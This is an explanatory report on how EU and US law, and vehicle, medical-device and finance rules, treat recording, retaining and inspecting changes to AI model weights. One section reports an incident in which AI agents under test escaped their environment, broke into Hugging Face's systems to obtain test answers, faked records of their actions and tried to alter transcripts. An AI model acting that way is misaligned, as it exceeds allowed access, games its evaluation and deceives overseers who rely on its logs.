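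The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The developer updates it at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs, any safeguards that failed, and other contributing factors. The developer keeps the documentation for at least five years.

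Samwald and colleagues recognise that the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a developer hears of an incident, and they want developers to keep track of it beforehand. But they don't require anyone to keep the checkpoint. The chapter's security rules require developers to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, so the Code allows deletion. A developer could file every report on time and still be unable to rerun the customer's question on the model that answered it. Its root cause analysis would then depend on old logs and test results, and the Code only requires the analysis to be accurate to the best of the developer's knowledge.

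### The one-third guideline for downstream modifiers

A downstream modifier, such as the pharmacy, changes a model that another company released. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

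Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One-third of that is 10²⁵. The table compares this threshold with some modifications of the same model.

| Modification | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 4.2 trillion tokens | About 10²⁵ | All of it |
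| Fine-tuning twice on 40,000 conversations of 500 tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10⁷), or about 10²⁰ | One part in 100,000 |
| Editing one fact, on a generous estimate | 10²⁰ | One part in 100,000 |
| Merging with a model of the same size, at three operations per weight | 1.2 × 10¹² | One part in 8 trillion |

The pharmacy could repeat its fine-tuning every day for 250 years without reaching the threshold. Merging also falls far below it, although Ma and colleagues found that a merge can make a model much less safe. A merge might reach the threshold if the Commission counted the operations used to train the second parent, but not if that parent were small.

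The Commission has a reasonable case for setting the threshold so high. If every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model, hundreds of thousands of small companies, researchers and hobbyists would have to document models they did not design, often without the information to do it. The Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, so even a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. That would be enough for an investigator, provided the original developer has documented the rest.

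Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, as the studies of emergent misalignment showed. The guidelines leave some room for this, since one-third is an indicator and not a fixed limit. They are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the Act. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" above one-third, so a company that merged two models would have little reason to expect regulators to treat it as a provider.

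The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies another gap. The guidelines do not explain whether separate modifications count together toward the one-third threshold. If a company fine-tunes a model five times, using 8% of the original training compute each time, the total is 40%, but each modification is below the threshold. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case the combined figure counts.

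The other gap concerns changes below the threshold. Orrick reads the rules as implying that the original provider usually remains responsible for the modified model, at least if the modifier doesn't sell it under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider about the change, so the provider could be responsible for documentation it lacks the information to write.

Orrick suggests closing this gap with a contractual duty to report modifications and a contractual right to audit them. That could work between two companies with a commercial licence, but it is much harder for open-source models, because a developer may lose its exemption if its licence restricts modification too heavily.

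### State laws in the United States

The US laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in their own later fine-tuning and other material modifications. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the release date and intended uses, and the largest developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially modified" and doesn't require the report to include a hash or a list of parent models.

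SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both laws and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm. One of those three covers unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. An employee's unauthorised edit that killed someone would therefore count, but an approved fine-tuning run with the same result might not.

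The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Even when a developer has to file a report, it needs little more than the date and a short summary, so an investigator could not tell from it which weights were involved.

California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, has no computing threshold, so it applies to much smaller companies. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California must post a summary of the data used to develop it, and must do so again before releasing a substantial modification. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and explicitly includes the results of fine-tuning. If the pharmacy chain operated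 in California, it would probably have to describe the 40,000 conversations, including whether they contained personal information and when the chain collected them.

AB 2013 fits edits and merges less well. Both can materially change a system, but an edit may involve no dataset, and the engineer behind a merge may know nothing about the other parent model's training data. The notice is also only a general summary for the public, so the investigator would learn from it that customer conversations went into the model, but not which ones went into which checkpoint.

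### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies through national laws to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

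For a model's weights, much depends on the directive's definition of a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

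Neither condition depends on the amount of computing. Suppose the hospital that licensed checkpoint B edits it to raise the maximum dose it states for a medicine, and the new figure is wrong. The edit falls far below the Commission's one-third threshold, but it could make the hospital liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. If a patient is harmed, the court will want to know whether the answer came from B or from the hospital's edited copy, and a logged root hash would settle that quickly.

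The directive also gives claimants a way to get such records. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

This rule applies to evidence that the company has "at its disposal", which could seem to favour companies that keep no records, but another rule limits that advantage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its connection to the harm, and the claim is at least likely, the court can presume what the claimant could not prove. A company without records would then struggle to rebut the presumption. Judges will decide how often to make this presumption, and no court has yet applied the rule to a fine-tuned model.

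A company can normally face claims for ten years after a product goes on the market, or up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period for the modified product. To defend itself, a company therefore has good reason to keep its records and checkpoints longer than the five years the Code sets for incident documents.

### Demanding records after the Hugging Face breach

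In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of its models with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

The breach was an early test of the reporting laws. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the AI Act required a report, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be covered, partly because the Act's duties are tied to placing a model on the market, and the main model in this case was never meant for release.

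Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under the state laws. The harm was too small for three of the four categories. For the fourth, it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to solve the task, and the link to a future catastrophe was weak. The two lawyers object that a duty to report should not depend on such questions, because officials often need a report before they can judge them.

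The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states then had to write to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve all materials relating to the "pre-release model" and warning of court sanctions if it did not. The agents had first posted on an unauthorised message board on 12 May, almost 12 weeks earlier. US courts generally expect companies to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but a checkpoint overwritten in June would already have been gone by August.

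The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which OpenAI is legally obliged to answer, went further. It demands all materials on the model and every earlier version of each document. If any of these no longer exist, OpenAI must name the person who destroyed them and explain when, how and why. The subpoena's definition of a document comes from the federal rules of evidence, under which numbers in any form can be a "writing", so the demand arguably covers the weights. But the delivery instructions call for page images on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive, which suggests that the lawyers were thinking of emails.

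Members of Congress asked more precise questions about the weights. On 10 August, Representative Casar's office (2026) sent OpenAI 23 questions from 29 members. They asked for the name and version of each model because public reports did not make clear whether these were two models or two versions of one. They also asked whether OpenAI was using the same versions elsewhere, whether the models had the usual safety training or were modified copies, and whether forthcoming models belonged to the same family. An investigator with a lineage record could answer most of these questions within a few hours.

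OpenAI's technical report of 26 August established that there were two models. It calls the internal one "IM1", according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A label like this identifies a model but not necessarily a checkpoint. If OpenAI kept training IM1 between May and July, the agents that first reached the internet and those that attacked Hugging Face may have had different weights.

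Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs or explained who classified the models' risk level and when. Outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says they were limited to a single week of data. Either way, the investigators could not examine what happened in May.

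Casar also reports that the investigators found agents faking records of their own actions and trying to alter transcripts. A company whose models can write to its logs therefore has to protect the logs from the models as well as from its staff.

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, sending 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The Next Web notes that Hawley's letter sets a deadline but is not a subpoena. It says the most useful remaining questions are why the tests restarted on 8 July and who authorised the restart. An approval entry in an audit trail should record the answers to both.

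Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other compliance materials, and that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. The Office can also request access to a model for testing. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). These powers began on 2 August, after the breach. The Next Web reported that the unit using them has 36 people, so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

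The usual objection to handing over such records is that they contain trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, and they can request information from the Model Documentation Form only if it is strictly necessary for their work. In return, developers who follow the Code give the AI Office their Model Reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish but requires them to keep the full text for five years. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to protect trade secrets when they order disclosure.

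These safeguards address most of the objection when a regulator or judge asks for the records. Casar's demand that OpenAI publish its logs is harder to defend, since the logs could reveal working attack methods and business secrets. A confidential review with access to records from the whole period would have been a better response to the complaints about the outside investigation.

### Duties by type of change

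Incident-reporting rules and product liability are based on harm, so they can apply to any type of change to the weights. The duties in the table depend on the type of change, and none of them requires a company to keep the resulting checkpoint.

| Change | Where the original developer records it under the EU Code | Must a downstream modifier document it under the EU guidelines? | Does it require a new notice under California's AB 2013? |
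|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | Training and data fields; also the Model Report if it materially affects the risks | Normally only above one-third of the original operations | Yes, if it materially changes functionality or performance |
| Training an adapter | The same | Almost never | The same |
| Edit | No field of its own | Almost never | Possibly, though there may be no dataset to describe |
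| Deletion | No field of its own; the GDPR separately requires proof of erasure for personal data | Rarely, unless the modifier retrains much of the model | Possibly, if it materially changes functionality or performance |
| Merge | Names and versions of general-purpose parents, without proportions | Almost never, unless the other parent's training counts | Possibly, though the other parent's data may be unknown |
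| Quantisation | No field of its own | Almost never | Only if it materially changes functionality or performance |
| Distillation | Teachers, under synthetic data | The student is usually a new model, with full documentation if it is general-purpose | Yes, for a new public system, including its use of synthetic data |

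## How vehicles, medical devices and finance record changes

Carmakers, medical device companies and stockbrokers already follow more precise rules for recording changes. A carmaker has to list the relevant software in a vehicle before and after each update, with data for checking every file. A US stockbroker that relies on an audit trail has to be able to restore the original version of any altered record. Both requirements would help people who investigate model weights. But these rules rely on engineers knowing which parts of a product a change affects and on regulators knowing who made it, and with AI models they often don't.

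### A steering update under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to cars, lorries, trailers and tractors, and has been in force since January 2021. The EU's official Spanish text, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2021), defines software as digital data and instructions, so the weights of a neural network in a car would count as software.

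Suppose a carmaker retrains the network that keeps its cars in lane, because it sometimes mistakes a strip of tar for a lane marking. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an English copy of the original text, the carmaker has to do the following:

1. Identify the cars that should get the update, and confirm that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software.
2. Assess whether the update affects any system that needed official approval, and whether the old test results still cover the car.
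3. Record the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether the company asked an authority to approve it, and confirmation that it passed its tests.
4. Enter the software versions before and after the update in a register, with hashes or similar data for checking the files.

The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, which links the software to a particular approval. Steering falls under UN Regulation 79, so the number in an example from the testing company UL starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own version identifier. The register for the lane-keeping update might look like this, with invented numbers and shortened hashes.

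| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | RX79-0041 | RX79-0042 |
| Lane-keeping network | Version 3.1, hash 6b0e | Version 3.2, hash f417 |
| Steering control program | Version 8.0, hash 22c9 | Version 8.0, hash 22c9 |

The carmaker has to change the identification number only if the update leads to a new or extended approval. UL recommends a different number for every software version, which is better for an investigator. If the number stayed at RX79-0041, two cars could show the same number but steer with different weights. The list of target cars would only partly help an investigator tell them apart, because some owners may not have installed the update.

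An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port, and the carmaker has to protect the number against unauthorised changes. Authorities can also ask for the register and the list of target cars, for example during a recall or a periodic inspection, so they can compare what is in the car with what the carmaker recorded.

An authority certifies the carmaker's system for managing updates for up to three years at a time and can check that system at any time. It does not have to approve every update. The carmaker must notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's technical performance or the required documentation, and the authority can then accept them or ask for another test report. Documents from the original approval must remain available for ten years after production ends. The carmaker must also store records of later updates, but the paragraph that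 requires this sets no retention period.

Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the "01 series" of amendments as requiring an identification number for every approval that the carmaker assesses when it updates a registered vehicle. Systems that the carmaker does not plan to update would be exempt. The regulators have been given this interpretation but have not adopted it.

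### Retraining a medical device under an approved plan

In the United States, a company that changes a medical device may have to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which would be slow for a product retrained every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the FDA reviews the company's plan for future changes together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission.

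Suppose the device is a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Its plan might contain these entries.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain every quarter on images from new X-ray machines, for the same bones and the same purpose |
| Method for developing, testing and releasing them | Test on 2,000 X-rays kept out of training; release only if the program finds at least 95% of fractures, with false alarms on at most 8% of healthy bones |
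| Assessment of their impact | Retraining could make results worse on older machines, so report the scores for each type of machine |

In March the retrained program finds 96% of fractures with few false alarms, and the company releases it. In June the next version finds only 94%, so the March version stays in use. In September the company wants the program to look for bone tumours as well. The plan doesn't cover that, so the company has to go back to the FDA. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

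The FDA approves the plan, and the company's staff decide whether each version meets it. An investigator therefore needs the test results for the version in use and the edition of the plan that applied at the time. RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA added a section on version control for these plans to its final guidance. IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, warns that countries have adopted such plans differently, so a retraining that needs no new submission in the United States might need one elsewhere.

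The FDA's rule on electronic records, Part 11, is older and binding. Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails and forbids changes that obscure earlier entries. If a tester enters the June score as 96% and a colleague later corrects it to 94%, the trail must show both entries. It would also show the change if a manager had raised 94% to 96% to get the new version released.

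The company has to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it belongs to, and the FDA may review and copy it. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules for devices have followed the international standard ISO 13485, which requires companies to keep records for the device's lifetime, as the company defines it, and for no less than two years after release. Part 11 protects the record of the retraining but doesn't by itself require the company to keep the replaced weights.

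Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls the audit-trail clause one of the most under-implemented requirements, although it dates from 1997. Many companies log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025) adds that the FDA enforces some of the audit-trail provisions at its discretion, but the other rules that require the records apply in full.

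### Banks' models and brokers' records

SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' models until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it, along with several older documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies plan to request information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

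Suppose a financial group owns a bank and a brokerage, and both use a conventional statistical model to flag unusual activity in customers' accounts. The group's engineers retrain the model in June.

For banks, the guidance doesn't automatically require a record when a model is retrained. It describes an inventory of models as common practice and recommends "adequate" documentation, without specifying the contents or a retention period. SR 11-7 was more specific about the inventory, which was supposed to show when each model was last updated and who was responsible for developing and validating it. Bank examiners can still use their general powers to ask for whatever records exist.

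The new guidance is more useful on approval. It recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use. The pharmacy's engineers could have done the same on 24 March, when they deployed checkpoint C without new tests.

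The brokerage has firmer duties under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers that keep electronic records once had to store them in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have had a second option, an audit trail, which the SEC introduced so that brokers could use their ordinary business systems. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the trail must include:

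- every modification or deletion of a record;
- the date and time of each action;
- the identity of the person responsible, where applicable;
- whatever else is necessary to re-create the original record.

Brokers must keep some records for six years and many others for three, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two years. Brokers must be ready to produce them immediately for the SEC, the industry's self-regulatory organisations and state securities regulators. A broker that closes down must still keep its records for the rest of the period.

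The rule also requires a brokerage to keep its reports on unusual account activity for 18 months or be able to produce them on request. Suppose the SEC asks in September for a March report that the brokerage didn't save. The brokerage runs the March data through its current system. If a system change in June means that it can't reproduce the report in its original format, it has to attach an explanation of every system change that affected the report.

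But retraining can change a report's content without changing its format. The new weights might flag 55 accounts instead of 40, and it is unclear whether the brokerage would have to explain anything. If it had kept the old checkpoint and the data, it could produce the March report again.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nobody noticed that one server had the wrong software. The SEC described the failure in an order of October 2013.

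In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. No colleague reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated a disused function on the server the technician had missed, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after Knight had filled the customers' orders. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

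Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused the old function to run on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which concerned the SEC's market access rule rather than Rule 17a-4. A list of the code's hash on each server would have shown that one of the eight differed from the rest, and the engineers could have switched off only that server. The same check would work for model weights, if a person or program acts on a mismatch.

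### Useful rules for model weights

| Rule | What triggers a record? | Who approves the change? | How long must the company keep it? | Who may inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Every software update for a type of vehicle | The carmaker; the authority reviews changes that affect technical performance or required documents | Ten years after production ends for the original approval documents; no stated period for update records | Approval authorities and the technical services that work for them |
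| FDA change control plan | Each change under the plan | The FDA approves the plan, and the company each version | The device's lifetime, and at least two years | The FDA |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Creating, changing or deleting an electronic record | Authorised staff | As long as the underlying record | The FDA |
| US bank guidance | No fixed trigger | The bank, ideally after independent review | No stated period | Bank examiners |
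| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Modifying or deleting a required record | No approval required | Mostly three or six years | The SEC, self-regulatory organisations and state regulators |

UN Regulation 156 is the best precedent for recording changes to weights. Its register has no threshold for computing power, so a carmaker that edited one weight in the lane-keeping network would have to record the new version. Similar rules would have required the pharmacy's staff, before deploying C, to write down whether B's test results still covered it and to check whether it was compatible with the servers, some of which it later crashed. The same compatibility check would suit an adapter and its base model.

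A number that inspectors can read from the product would be just as useful for an online AI service. The provider could return a checkpoint identifier with every answer, and customers could save it without needing access to the weights. Regulators would need the register that links the identifier to a root hash. Unlike the RXSWIN, the identifier should change with every new checkpoint, because nobody can tell in advance which changes will matter.

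Rule 17a-4 could be a model for a stricter storage standard. It does not cover model weights, but if a regulator applied its audit-trail option to them, a company would have to be able to re-create any checkpoint it had replaced. For most fine-tuned models, that would mean keeping a copy. The AI Act has no such requirement, and any new one would need an exception for deletion requests.

The rule also covers records that an outside company stores for a broker. The company can sign a statement that the records belong to the broker and that it will not impede an inspection. A hospital that uses a model through an online service could ask the provider for a similar promise about the deployment log.

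### Changes with effects everywhere

A carmaker can usually list the systems that an update may affect, because engineers design steering, brakes and lights as separate systems with known connections. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a language model's weights have no such divisions. An accurate record of a weight change would often have to list everything as possibly affected, which wouldn't help testers decide what to check.

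More testing only partly makes up for this. Suppose the pharmacy asks its assistant 300 questions on each of 200 subjects after every update, or 60,000 questions in all. If all 300 answers on a subject are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would answer all 300 correctly about 5% of the time. If 1,000 customers a week ask about that subject, ten might get a wrong answer.

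The FDA's approach works for the fracture program because the program has one task and each X-ray has a correct answer, so a fixed set of images covers most of what the program does. Such a plan could also suit a narrow AI product, such as a dose calculator whose developer updates it when manufacturers change their instructions. The plan would need to include tests on subjects the update was not supposed to affect. It should also limit the number of changes before a full review, because damage from repeated edits can build up. For a general chatbot, neither the company nor the regulator could list in advance everything that has to stay the same.

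### Modifiers without a manufacturer

All these regimes depend on a company that the authorities can find. Carmakers need approval to sell a type of vehicle, the FDA regulates device makers, and brokers have to register with the SEC. But anyone can download an open-weight model, merge it with another and publish the result under a false name.

Vehicle regulators face a similar problem when one company builds a van's chassis and another turns it into an ambulance, much as one company may fine-tune another's model. GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* lists a February 2026 proposal on how to apply UN Regulation 156 to vehicles built in several stages. The regulators were therefore still working on the problem five years after the regulation came into force. Their case is easier than that of model weights because the builders are established companies and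 the finished ambulance must be registered before it can use the road.

For open-weight models, it makes more sense to put the duty on whoever deploys the model. The US bank guidance similarly recommends that a bank validate and monitor a model from an outside supplier even if the supplier won't reveal the code or the data. A hospital that downloads a merged model could hash the files, keep a copy, test the model and record who approved it. A regulator could inspect all of this without finding the person who made the merge, though the model's earlier history might still be unknown.

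Criminals and people who run a model privately would escape such a duty. Recalls would also be difficult. A carmaker that finds a fault in its lane-keeping network can send a correction to every car on its list, but the developer of an open-weight model has no list of the copies, and people who have downloaded a faulty version can keep using it.
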